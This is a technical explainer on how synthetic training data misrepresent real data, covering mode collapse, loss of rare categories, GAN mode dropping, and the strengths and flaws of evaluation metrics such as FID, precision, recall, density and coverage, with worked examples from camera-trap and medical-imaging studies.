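# How Synthetic Training Data Fails: Distribution Mismatch, Mode Collapse and the Loss of Rare Cases

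## What synthetic training data is and how it can misrepresent the real data

Synthetic training data are examples that a computer program generates for training a neural network, in place of examples recorded from the world, such as photographs, medical records or pages that people wrote. Engineers use them when real examples are scarce, private or expensive to label. They have done so since at least 1987, when the developers of Navlab, an early self-driving vehicle, used 1,200 artificial pictures of roads. Recent datasets are much larger. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic text and code for a single language model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source language models, reports about 10 trillion.

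To make synthetic training data, someone collects real data and fits a generator to them. The generator then produces synthetic examples, and a second model, called the downstream model, trains on those examples. Errors can enter at every step. The generator may learn the real data badly, or it may learn them well and still produce an unrepresentative sample by chance. A downstream model that trains only on the synthetic examples cannot detect these errors. Its performance ultimately matters on the target distribution, meaning the real cases it will be used on, with each kind at its real frequency.

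Four kinds of generator account for most of the work on the subject:

- A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. One turns random numbers into images, the other classifies images as real or generated, and training adjusts the image-maker so that the classifier makes more mistakes.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in small steps. Starting from pure noise, it arrives at a new image, and in text-to-image systems such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 a written prompt steers the result.
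- A language model produces text one token at a time by predicting what comes next. Engineers prompt it for exercises, dialogues or rewritten web pages.
- A simulator, often a video-game engine, renders scenes from three-dimensional models according to rules that people wrote. Its labels cost nothing, because the program already has a record of where it placed each object.

None of these designs protects rare groups by itself. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) points out that a GAN can drop minority groups while its overall quality scores stay good. Diffusion models don't guarantee coverage of these groups either, so someone has to measure that coverage. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) identifies a different weakness in simulators, which depend even more than other methods on their makers' assumptions about the world.

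### Three ways to get the deer wrong

Camera traps are cameras in the wild that take a picture when an animal passes. *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes* (Beery, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used a training set of 13,553 such photographs, of which 44 showed deer. Suppose an engineer trains a generator on these photographs and uses it to produce a new set of the same size. The new set can misrepresent the original in three ways.

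Distribution mismatch is most obvious when synthetic images look wrong. In *Lacking Data?*, Durand, Foucher and colleagues (2025) used DALL-E 2 to generate aerial images of muskoxen. When their prompt combined "muskox" with "nadir", the technical word for a view straight down, the model often returned a landscape seen from above containing animals seen at an angle. The team suspected that the model's training data contained few overhead images of muskoxen, and they found none when they searched 20 image-sharing sites. They discarded 84% of the images DALL-E 2 produced.

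Synthetic examples can also look realistic individually but be too similar to one another. A mode is a region where data are concentrated, such as a species, a pose or a style of picture. Mode collapse happens when a generator misses some modes or produces only a few typical outputs. Beery and colleagues used a simulator to control how varied their training images were. They rendered sets of 100,000 daytime deer, some with the pose, lighting and animal model all fixed, and others with one or more of these free to vary. The classifier recognised real deer best after training on the most varied set. Adding night scenes helped most of all, probably because about half of the real deer photographs were taken at night. Text has the same problem. The *K2-Horizon* team found that synthetic data easily collapse into a few repetitive patterns at trillions of tokens, and diversity became the main constraint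 on their design.

Finally, the set may contain varied and convincing opossums but almost no deer, a failure called under-representation. Strictly speaking, all three failures are distribution mismatches, because each makes the training data differ from the target distribution. Separating them is useful in practice because people can spot a malformed muskox by looking at one picture, but they can't spot a missing species that way, since every picture in the set may be perfect.

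### How a rare category disappears by chance

Under-representation does not even require a bad generator. Let q be the probability that one draw from the generator belongs to the rare category. A single draw misses the category with probability 1 − q. If the draws are independent, all M of them miss it with probability

(1 − q)^M.

For q = 0.001 and M = 1,000, this is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37. (For small q the expression is close to e^(−qM), so it is about 1/e whenever the expected number of examples is one.) Even a perfect generator that produces a thousand pictures will therefore leave out a one-in-a-thousand species more than a third of the time. The chance of getting at most one picture is about 74%, and one picture is not much to learn a species from. If the real distribution had a hundred species this rare, about 37 would be missing on average.

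Generating more pictures solves this version of the problem. With 3,000 pictures the risk of missing the species falls to 5%, and with 4,600 to 1%. Flaws in the generator are harder to fix because they change q. A generator that produces the species at half its real rate raises the original 37% risk to 61%. If mode collapse has pushed q to zero, the formula gives 1 for every M, so the deer will be missing however many pictures are generated. The loss can also compound in model collapse, the degradation of successive models that train on earlier models' output.

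### Why some training objectives tolerate a missing peak

Whether q drifts towards zero depends partly on what the generator's training penalises. The standard tool for thinking about this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is not symmetric. Write P for the real distribution and G for the generator's. The two directions are

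forward: D(P‖G) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / G(x)]

reverse: D(G‖P) = Σ G(x) log [G(x) / P(x)]

The weight in front of the logarithm scales errors by how often a case occurs in reality in the forward form, and by how often the generator produces it in the reverse form. *FlowCPO* (2026) explains that regions the model rarely visits therefore contribute little to the reverse form.

If half the real photographs show daytime scenes and half show night, the distribution has two equal peaks. For a generator that produces only daytime scenes, the night term in the forward sum is 0.5 × log(0.5/0), which is infinite. In the reverse sum, the night term has weight zero, leaving log(1/0.5), about 0.69. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on keeping the output of diffusion models diverse, draws the same contrast and calls the two behaviours mode-covering and mode-seeking. The table below uses natural logarithms, and its last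 two rows replace the night scenes with a rare species.

| Real photographs | Generator's output | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% day, 50% night | 100% day | infinite | 0.69 |
| 50% day, 50% night | 99.9% day, 0.1% night | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| 99% other animals, 1% deer | no deer | infinite | 0.010 |
| 99% other animals, 1% deer | 0.01% deer | 0.036 | 0.009 |

When a generator is too simple to reproduce both peaks, its errors depend on which form of the divergence is minimised. Suppose it can only fit a single bell curve to the two peaks. Minimising the forward divergence stretches the curve across both, so some generated pictures fall in the gap between them, with a half-light that appears in none of the real pictures. Minimising the reverse divergence fits the curve to one peak and misses the other.

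Forward training does not necessarily protect rare species. Language models learn to predict text by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimising the forward divergence, but this divergence can stay small even when a rare group nearly disappears. In the last row of the table, the generator has cut deer to a hundredth of their real frequency, and the forward penalty is only 0.036. The penalty becomes infinite only if the generator omits deer entirely. *TMPO* cites Pinsker's inequality, by which a forward divergence of at most δ means that each category's probability is off by at most √(δ/2). For a category that makes up 1% of the data, this bound rules out complete loss only when δ is below 0.0002. The choice of divergence also does not fully explain the behaviour of GANs, which often drop more modes than the reverse form would favour.

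### Why average accuracy hides the loss

Suppose the downstream model cannot recognise deer at all. If deer make up 1% of the test set, its accuracy falls by at most one percentage point, say from 95% to 94%. On a test set of 1,000 pictures, sampling error alone can move the score by more than that. In the real camera-trap collection, which has 44 deer in 13,553 pictures, missing every deer would lower accuracy by only about a third of a percentage point.

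A real example from medical imaging is worse, because the group's own accuracy also looked good. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on real chest X-rays to detect an enlarged heart. Its accuracy was 0.87 over the whole test set and 0.89 in one subgroup, mostly men with a high body mass index. But its sensitivity in that subgroup, the share of actual cases it caught, was about 0.10. Most people in the subgroup did not have the condition, so a model that nearly always answered "no" scored well. Clustering the images revealed this subgroup. Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across the clusters, but only from 0.39 to 0.60 across groups defined by hospital records, such as sex or age.

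In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019) found performance gaps of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. They also note that serious diseases tend to be less common than mild ones, so average performance may well hide failures on the cases that matter most.

### Train on synthetic, test on real

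All of this assumes a test set of real cases, but engineers who lack real training data may be tempted to test on synthetic data too.

*Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs* (Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch, 2017) proposed a test called "Train on Synthetic, Test on Real". A downstream model is trained only on the generator's output and scored on real examples that the generator never saw. In a trial on handwritten digits, a classifier trained on real digits reached an accuracy of 0.991 on real test digits. One trained on synthetic digits reached 0.975, which means it made nearly three times as many errors.

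They also ran the test backwards, training on real digits and testing on synthetic ones, and got 0.988. This version checks whether the synthetic examples are realistic and match their labels, but it does not detect mode collapse. A generator that produced one perfect deer repeatedly would score 100%, because a competent classifier would recognise that deer every time. A classifier trained only on copies of that deer, however, would likely do poorly on real deer. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) runs the test in both directions on modern text-to-image models, alongside coverage metrics, which estimate how much of the real data the synthetic examples cover.

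There is also a mathematical reason to insist on real test data. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, assume that the synthetic labels are correct and ask when a classifier that succeeds on synthetic data will also succeed on real data. If the generator gives some probability to everything that occurs in reality, and not too little to any of it, the usual learning guarantees carry over to real data. If it leaves a region uncovered, a flexible enough classifier can be almost perfect on synthetic data and almost as wrong as possible in that region, because no synthetic example constrains it there. Neither more synthetic data nor any score computed from synthetic data alone can rule this out.

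The team showed that a classifier can do almost perfectly on realistic synthetic images and still misclassify nearly all real ones. They took 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears, had a vision-language model caption them, and fed the captions to four current image generators. They then trained a classifier on synthetic images with correct labels and real images with reversed labels. Its error was at most 0.5% on synthetic images and 99.25% on real ones. Such a classifier would not arise by accident. When the team trained 90 different architectures normally on synthetic images, the synthetic and real errors rose and fell together, with an r² of up to 0.92 for one generator. A synthetic test therefore probably helps rank ordinary models, but it doesn't show how large their error on real images is, which is usually what one wants to know.

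"Train on synthetic, test on real" can still hide poor performance on some groups, because it also yields a single average accuracy figure unless someone breaks it down by group.

### Synthetic data alone, or added to real data

The same synthetic images can look harmful or helpful depending on how they are tested. Training on them alone tests whether they can replace real examples, while augmentation, which adds them to a real training set, tests only whether they contribute something the real examples lack.

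Durand and colleagues tried both with muskox images. They trained on 96 real images, 96 synthetic images, or all 192, and always tested on real aerial photographs.

| Training images | Missed animals per patch | False detections per patch |
|---|---|---|
| 96 real | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 96 synthetic | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| 96 real and 96 synthetic | 0.32 | 0.45 |

The synthetic images were a poor substitute for real ones but apparently a useful supplement, although they brought more false alarms. But the synthetic images were smaller, so the synthetic-only model trained on fewer than half as many image patches as the real-only one. The combined set was larger than either, and the team could not separate the effect of the images' content from that of their number. The gain in recall, the share of animals found, was not statistically significant. Synthetic data alone can also outperform real data. *It's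 All Training* (2026) describes a small language model pretrained entirely on synthetic text generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. The same model pretrained on web text trailed it by double digits, even after further training.

Adding synthetic examples of a rare species can reduce errors on that species, but adding too many can increase errors on others. With 120 simulated deer in the training set, Beery and colleagues cut the classifier's deer error at unfamiliar camera locations by 28%. With 100,000, they cut it by 39%, and the error on other species barely changed. With 1.4 million, the deer error fell by 88%, but the average error on the other species rose by 13%. Deer were by then heavily over-represented, with 1.4 million in the training set against 2,514 opossums, the next most common animal, and the classifier had started to label other animals as deer.

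Repeating the 44 real photographs until deer were as common as in the simulated sets worked less well than leaving the collection unchanged, because the classifier memorised those pictures. Cutting the same 44 deer out and pasting them onto empty backgrounds worked much better. New deer have to differ from the old ones in some way, and *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* similarly notes that boosting a minority group is more like extrapolating than filling gaps between known cases. This variety comes from the generator's assumptions, which may be wrong, but they can be useful without being right in every detail. Inside the trained network, the simulated deer formed a cluster almost entirely separate from the real ones, yet the classifier still recognised more real deer than before.

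## Adversarial image generators that omit parts of their data, and how omissions are measured

Researchers first described mode collapse in GANs, which dominated image synthesis for years before diffusion models overtook them. Some of the early experiments are still unusually clear because they used artificial data with a known number of modes, so researchers could count how many a generator missed. Many of the scores that engineers now use to look for gaps in a generator's output date from the same period.

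### How a generator can score well while skipping modes

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the design as a game. The generator G turns its random numbers z, called a code, into a picture G(z), and the classifying network, called the discriminator D, returns D(x), an estimate of the probability that a picture x is real. Both networks train on the same quantity V, which the discriminator's updates push up and the generator's updates push down:

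min_G max_D V(D, G) = E_real[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first term is an average over real pictures and the second an average over generated ones. For a fixed generator, the discriminator that maximises V is

D*(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x)),

where p_real and p_gen are the probabilities of x under the real distribution and the generator's. If the two distributions match, D* equals 1/2 everywhere and V equals −log 4. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that V can go no lower against an ideal discriminator, and that only a perfect match gets it there. Any other generator adds twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, one from each distribution to an even mixture of the two. In theory, then, skipping a mode always costs something.

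The penalty for omitting a rare mode is tiny. Suppose 1% of the real photographs show deer, and the generator produces every other animal in the right proportions but no deer. The ideal discriminator returns 1 for a deer and 0.99/1.99, or 0.497, for anything else. With a perfect generator, it would return 0.5 for every image. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.0035, out of a maximum of 0.69. If the generator instead omitted night scenes that made up half the data, the divergence would be 0.22.

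The generator also has no direct access to the deer it is missing. Real pictures appear only in the first term of V, which doesn't contain G, so they affect the generator only by changing the discriminator. The generator learns from how the discriminator's score varies around the pictures it already produces, and the scores around foxes and opossums don't necessarily lead it towards deer. Srivastava, Valkov and colleagues (2017) point out in *VEEGAN* that if the discriminator is flat in some region, the generator gets no signal there and can lose a mode.

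Alternating the updates makes the problem worse. Against a fixed discriminator, a generator does best by repeatedly producing the single picture with the highest score. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, therefore describe each generator update as a partial collapse towards one point. The discriminator then learns to give that point a low score, the generator moves to another, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. When they trained a generator on eight small clusters of points arranged in a ring, it moved from cluster to cluster and never had much of its output on more than one at a time. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned against training the generator too long between discriminator updates, to avoid what they called "the Helvetica scenario".

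A discriminator of limited size can also fail to detect omissions. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) summarises an earlier theoretical result that a generator can come within ε of the best possible score against a discriminator of size n with only about n log n / ε² distinct pictures. The generator may produce far too few distinct pictures even if none of them copies a training example.

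"Mode collapse" has two meanings in this literature, which *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes using the example of a generator trained on animal pictures. The generator may never produce a lizard, or it may turn two very different input codes into the same picture of a lizard. Either can happen without the other. The first is the main problem for synthetic training data, because a model trained on the generated pictures never encounters the codes.

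### Counting modes when the right answer is known

The simplest test uses points on a plane instead of images. The real data form 25 small round clusters (Gaussian distributions) on a five-by-five grid. After training, the experimenters draw 2,500 points from the generator and call a point high-quality if it lies within three standard deviations of a cluster's centre. A cluster counts as found if it has at least one high-quality point.

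Srivastava's group and Lin's group both ran this test on plain and modified GANs. The first three rows of the table come from Srivastava's group and the last two from Lin's.

| Generator | Clusters found, of 25 | High-quality points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 3.3 | 0.5% |
| Unrolled GAN | 23.6 | 16% |
| VEEGAN | 24.6 | 40% |
| Plain GAN, second group | 17.3 | 94.8% |
| PacGAN, packs of four | 24.8 | 93.6% |

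An unrolled GAN computes each generator update as though the discriminator had taken several steps in response, so the generator no longer benefits from collapsing onto one point. VEEGAN adds a third network that maps data back to the generator's input codes. If real data from a mode the generator omits don't map to plausible codes, the training objective penalizes the mismatch. PacGAN gives the discriminator several samples at once, all real or all generated, because a lack of variety is easier to detect in a group than in a single sample.

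The results for the two plain GANs differ by a factor of five, which is a good reason not to quote either figure as the number of modes a GAN loses. Srivastava and colleagues say in a footnote that a plain GAN can find all 25 clusters with the right settings. Comparisons within each group's own set-up are safer. The ring experiment by Srivastava and colleagues also shows that a GAN can produce realistic points while missing most of the data. The plain GAN put 99.3% of its points close to a cluster, but they were all near the same one of the eight clusters.

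A harder test, stacked MNIST, combines three random handwritten digits in each training picture, one in each colour channel, which makes 1,000 possible combinations. A separate classifier identifies the digits in 26,000 generated pictures. In Srivastava's experiment, DCGAN, a widely used convolutional GAN, produced 99 of the combinations and VEEGAN produced 150. Lin and colleagues' own DCGAN produced 79. After they changed its discriminator to take pairs of pictures, it produced all 1,000 in each of ten runs.

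In Metz and colleagues' experiments, the size of the discriminator strongly affected how many combinations the GAN produced. When the discriminator was a quarter the size of the generator, a standard GAN produced 31 combinations, and one with ten steps of unrolling produced 327. Doubling the discriminator's size raised these counts to 628 without unrolling and 817 with it.

These counts can overstate coverage, because a combination counts as found if it appears in just one recognisable picture among 26,000. A faithful generator would produce each combination about 26 times, but one that produced a combination at a twenty-sixth of that rate would still have it counted as found 63% of the time. The experimenters therefore also report the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between the generated combinations and an even spread. DCGAN's was 3.4, which makes its output about as concentrated as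 an even spread over 33 combinations, although 99 appeared at least once.

Packing also doesn't solve the problem of rare groups. In the camera-trap example, pairing samples raises the ideal penalty for missing the night scenes from 0.22 to 0.38. The penalty for missing deer doubles from 0.0035 to 0.0069, but that is still only 1% of the maximum. Each combination in stacked MNIST is rare too, at one in a thousand, but a generator can produce all 1,000 by learning ten digits in each channel and mixing them freely, whereas it can't produce an unusual animal that way.

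### Estimating variety from duplicates

Real photographs don't come with a known list of modes. Arora and Zhang's solution was to borrow the birthday paradox, the fact that among 23 people two probably share a birthday. A batch of s pictures contains s(s − 1)/2 pairs. If a generator chooses evenly among N distinct pictures, each pair matches with probability 1/N, so the chance of no match at all is roughly

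e^(−s²/2N).

If a generator can produce N distinct pictures, all equally likely, the probability that a batch of s pictures contains no duplicates falls to one half when s is about 1.18√N. Duplicates in about half of all batches of size s therefore suggest that N, the size of the generator's support, is of order s². Exact duplicates almost never occur in images, so Arora and Zhang had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs in each batch and checked by eye whether any were near-duplicates.

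They tried this on generators trained on CelebA, which contains just over 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Batches of about 400 faces from DCGAN contained duplicates at least half the time, which suggests it could produce at most about 160,000 distinct faces, or about 115,000 by the more exact formula. A variant called ALI needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates as often, which gives an estimate of around a million. The duplicated faces didn't closely resemble anything in the training set, so the generators had not just memorised it.

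On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the variety of a single generator's output differed greatly between categories. Duplicates appeared in batches of 50 cars or 50 frogs, suggesting about 2,500 distinct pictures of each, fewer than the 6,000 of each in the dataset. For aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships, duplicates appeared only in batches of 500.

The estimate can be wrong because the standard birthday theorem assumes uniform sampling, as *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) notes, and generators don't sample uniformly. Arora and Zhang give the example of a generator that produces one picture 10% of the time and has unlimited variety otherwise. Twenty samples would probably contain a duplicate, and the test would wrongly suggest a support of a few hundred. They reply that such a generator has failed anyway, which seems fair, but it means that the test detects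 repetition more reliably than it measures N. The test also depends on sharp pictures, because Arora and Zhang could not decide what counted as a duplicate among the blurry ones from variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator.

Arora and Zhang also found that variety grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. Lin and colleagues didn't find as clear a relation when they repeated the test on faces with four discriminator sizes. From the smallest to the largest, duplicates appeared in 100%, 42%, 86% and 65% of DCGAN's batches of 1,024. With paired samples, the figures were 33%, 0%, 0% and 17%. They examined only 20 batches per setting, so the individual percentages are rough, but duplicates were less frequent with pairing at all four sizes.

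### Finding out which objects are missing

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured which kinds of object a generator leaves out, which a birthday estimate cannot show. They used a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of a picture with one of 336 kinds of object. They ran it on 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 real ones and compared the average area each kind of object took up. Generated pictures of churches had too few people, cars and fences. A Progressive GAN trained on bedrooms left out people, cushions, carpets and lamps. A newer generator, StyleGAN, matched the real bedrooms much better, but still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

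To check whether the people were present but too badly drawn for the segmentation network to recognise, the team took real photographs containing the missing objects and searched for the closest picture that the later layers of the generator could produce. Anything the whole generator can make, its later layers can make too, so an image the later layers cannot produce is also impossible for the full generator. In the reconstructions, large human figures were missing and the surrounding scene filled the space where they had been. The same search reconstructed the generator's own pictures almost perfectly, so a faulty search is an unlikely explanation.

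The method can compare only the 336 kinds of object that the segmentation network recognises, so it would not detect the omission of a dog breed or an unusual illness.

### Training a classifier on BigGAN's pictures

"Train on synthetic, test on real" is a more direct check. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) applied it to BigGAN-deep, then among the best GANs, in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*. BigGAN-deep generates pictures of any requested category in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

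Training a classifier on GAN-generated images instead of the original photographs lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 27.9% when only its first guess counted, and by 41.6% when any of its first five guesses could be correct. Generators of that period could nevertheless come close to real data on the most popular measure of image quality. Two generators that do not train against a discriminator, VQ-VAE-2 and Hierarchical Autoregressive Models, did substantially better than the GANs. Breaking the results down by category also revealed categories that the generators had failed to capture, which nobody had reported before.

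A fall in accuracy doesn't prove that modes are missing, since malformed or mislabelled pictures would also lower accuracy. *This dataset does not exist* (2019) offers some evidence that a lack of variety was part of the problem. It describes ways of drawing more diverse pictures from BigGAN, and classifiers trained on them did better than classifiers trained on random samples. Some of the loss in accuracy therefore came from how people sampled the generator, not only from what it had learned.

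GANs are no longer the leading image generators, a change that Wang, Schmedding and Huber (2023) attribute to diffusion models. Their paper, *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data*, compared the two on CIFAR-10, using StyleGAN-XL, a late GAN, and LSGM, a diffusion model. Classifiers trained on either generator's pictures did worse on real photographs than a classifier trained on real ones, and the loss was larger with the GAN. Accuracy was much higher in the reverse test, where a classifier trained on real photographs correctly labelled 98.7% of StyleGAN-XL's pictures and 93.5% of LSGM's.

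That asymmetry suggests that the generated pictures weren't badly distorted, since a classifier trained on real photographs would probably have struggled with them if they were. Wang and colleagues conclude that both generators rarely or never produced unusual content, such as a car in the sea, and they suggest that the diffusion model covered more. Their procedure may exaggerate the problem, though, because it included a filter that tends to discard strange but valid pictures. LSGM doesn't produce labels, so they used a classifier to assign them and kept only pictures labelled with more than 80% confidence. They filtered StyleGAN-XL's output in the same way.

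### What Fréchet Inception Distance mixes together

Training a new classifier for every generator is slow, so most comparisons use a score computed directly from two sets of pictures. The calculation usually starts with a feature extractor, a network that converts each picture into a list of numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space, where similar pictures should be close together.

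Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats the real points and the synthetic points as two bell-shaped clouds. It compares their means μ and their covariances Σ, which describe how widely the points spread and in which directions:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

Here r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better. In one dimension, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. Its main weakness is that different errors can give the same score. Suppose the real values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator with the correct mean scores 0.25 if its standard deviation is 0.5, which gives too little variety, or 1.5, which gives too many extreme values. A generator with the correct standard deviation also scores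 0.25 if its mean is off by 0.5.

A perfect FID score doesn't guarantee a match either. If half the real values are −1 and half are 1, a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1 gets an FID of zero, even though its values cluster around 0, which never occurs in the real data.

Bau and colleagues applied the same formula to the areas of objects in bedroom pictures and got 428 for an early generator called WGAN-GP, 85 for Progressive GAN and 23 for StyleGAN. The scores put the generators in a sensible order, but only the comparison of individual objects showed that StyleGAN still generated too few wardrobes.

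### Separate scores for fidelity and coverage

In 2018 Sajjadi and colleagues reported pairs of generators with similar FID but visibly different faults, and proposed replacing the single score with two, precision and recall. Precision, which measures fidelity, is the share of the generator's output that the real distribution could have produced. Recall is the share of the real distribution that the generator could have produced. Their method gave a curve of values and relied on a clustering step that was sensitive to its starting point. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues simplified it in 2019 by drawing a ball around each point, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set.

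Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, used the balls differently, to define two measures called density and coverage. The table gives these alongside Kynkäänniemi's versions of precision and recall, where N is the number of real points and M is the number of synthetic ones.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the M synthetic points that lie in at least one real point's ball |
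| Recall | Share of the N real points that lie in at least one synthetic point's ball |
| Density | For each synthetic point, the number of real points' balls containing it; add these up and divide by kM |
| Coverage | Share of the N real points whose ball contains at least one synthetic point |

Density gives more weight to points in crowded regions and, unlike the other measures, can exceed 1. Coverage draws balls only around real points, whereas recall draws them around synthetic ones. This makes recall sensitive to the few outliers that generators often produce. An outlier's nearest neighbour is far away, so its ball is large and can contain real points that are far from any generated image. In tests, adding such outliers raised recall by more than 11% for generated faces and more than 15% for generated bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%.

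Coverage was also better than recall at detecting modes that shrink gradually. Naeem and colleagues started with ten equal clusters and moved probability from nine of them to the tenth. Coverage fell steadily, but recall didn't fall until the tenth cluster held 90% of the output. In another test, the real and synthetic points came from the same 64-dimensional distribution, so every score should have been close to 1. Precision was 0.68 and recall was 0.67, while density was 1.06 and coverage was 0.97.

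### A point that counts as covered with nothing near it

Coverage has the same weakness as recall, with the roles reversed, as a small example on a line shows. Let the real points be 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and let the ball around each one reach to the nearest other real point (k = 1). The balls around 0, 1, 2 and 3 have radius 1. The nearest neighbour of 10 is 3, so its ball has radius 7 and stretches from 3 to 17.

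Suppose the generator produces 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.2. The first three cover the real points 0, 1, 2 and 3. The last is 6.8 away from 10, just inside the ball around 10, so coverage is 100% even though the generator produced nothing close to 10. Precision is also 100%. Only recall reflects the omission. It is 80%, because the synthetic balls are small and none of them contains 10.

If the last synthetic point moves from 3.2 to 2.9, coverage falls to 80% because 2.9 is 7.1 away from 10, even though the generator hasn't become meaningfully worse. If a synthetic outlier is then added at 20, recall becomes the misleading measure. The nearest synthetic neighbour of 20 is 2.9, so the ball around 20 extends past 10 and recall rises to 100%, while coverage correctly stays at 80%.

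Naeem and colleagues preferred balls around real points because real data contain fewer outliers than generated data. That choice is reasonable for judging overall quality but worrying for anyone looking for rare cases, which are often outliers in a real dataset. If a group has k members or fewer, each member's k-th neighbour lies outside the group, so the ball around that member reaches beyond the group. With k = 5, the value that Naeem and colleagues recommend, a species with five photographs can count as covered because of generated pictures of something else.

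### Typical regions and copied examples

Alaa and colleagues proposed another set of measures in 2022, in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*. Their α-precision is the share of synthetic points that fall inside the smallest region containing a share α of the real distribution, roughly its most typical part. A perfect generator scores α. If the typical 90% region contains 99% of the synthetic points, the generator is producing too many typical examples, a fault that would raise its ordinary precision. β-recall is the share of real points that fall inside the smallest region containing a share β of the synthetic distribution. Averaging the deviations from a perfect generator's score over all values of α or β gives a single number for each measure.

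Neither measure detects whether a generator merely copies its training data, which would give excellent fidelity and coverage but add nothing. Alaa and colleagues therefore added authenticity, the share of synthetic points that don't look like copies. A synthetic point looks like a copy if it is closer to its nearest real training point than that point is to any other real point. By this rule, all four synthetic points in the example on the line count as copies, although none was copied. The point at 3.2, for example, is 0.2 away from 3, while the closest real neighbour of 3 is 1 away. In a crowded region, any accurate generator will sometimes produce points this close to real ones, so a low score is a reason to look at the examples but doesn't prove memorisation.

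### How the feature extractor and sample size change the score

All these distances depend on the feature extractor, usually a network trained on ImageNet photographs. Naeem and colleagues scored the same generated images with such a network and with one of the same design whose weights were random. For generated digits, density was 0.047 with the ImageNet features and 0.491 with the random ones. For spectrograms of spoken digits, the choice of network changed coverage from 0.020 to 0.653.

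They trusted the higher figures because the recordings, though poor, did include a variety of digits. On human faces, which are closer to ImageNet's photographs, the two extractors showed the same trends. Random features are therefore a sensible check on unusual data, but even with them, a score can only reflect differences that the extractor preserves. If the extractor places two kinds of tumour at nearly the same point, a generator can omit one of them and its score will barely change.

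The number of pictures matters as well, even for a perfect generator. If real and synthetic points come from the same distribution and both sets are large, expected coverage is approximately

1 − (N / (N + M))^k.

With 10,000 real pictures and k = 5, the expected score is 0.97 for 10,000 synthetic pictures, 0.87 for 5,000, and above 0.99 for 20,000. Two generators can therefore be compared only if both supply the same number of pictures. The real set also needs to be large enough, because no score can measure whether a generator omits a species that is missing from the real sample.

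### Why a 2025 review found every metric flawed

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, turned the failures reported in earlier papers into a common set of tests. They applied these to six pairs of fidelity and diversity metrics, including all the ball-based ones above and the averaged versions of α-precision and β-recall. They concluded that all current metrics of this kind are flawed, including α-precision and β-recall, which van Breugel and van der Schaar had helped invent.

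The tests use simple artificial distributions, so it is usually clear how a metric should behave. The table shows how four diversity metrics performed when modes went missing or changed shape. Probabilistic recall is a 2023 variant of recall by Park and Kim.

| Change to the synthetic data | Recall | Coverage | β-recall | Probabilistic recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of ten modes disappear one at a time | pass | pass | fail | pass |
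| Nine of ten modes shrink together | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Real modes appear one by one, then invented ones | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| One wide mode replaces two narrow ones | fail | fail | fail | fail |

The second row agrees with Naeem and colleagues' findings on recall and coverage. A "pass" here means only that the score moved in roughly the right way. Räisä and colleagues separately checked whether scores came close to 0 or 1 when they should, and probabilistic recall failed this check for every test in the table.

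None of the metrics could reliably detect a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical, because the matching dimensions dominate the overall distance. A synthetic dataset that is wrong in only one respect could therefore get a good score. α-precision and β-recall came closest to passing this test, probably because they use a feature extractor trained on the data in question. Every metric's score also changed with the size of the dataset, and many were still changing at around 10,000 points.

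Räisä and colleagues advise engineers to use the metrics only to compare generators, not to judge whether a generator is good in absolute terms. The meaning of a given value can shift with the number of dimensions. An averaged α-precision of 0.5 was the best possible result in some 64-dimensional tests but indicated bad data in lower dimensions. The researchers also recommend checking how the score changes with dataset size and computing several metrics to see whether they agree.

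They prefer Kynkäänniemi's precision and the probabilistic versions of precision and recall for detecting lost or invented modes, but advise against Kynkäänniemi's precision and recall where outliers are a concern. Real datasets with rare groups tend to raise both concerns, which leaves probabilistic precision and recall.

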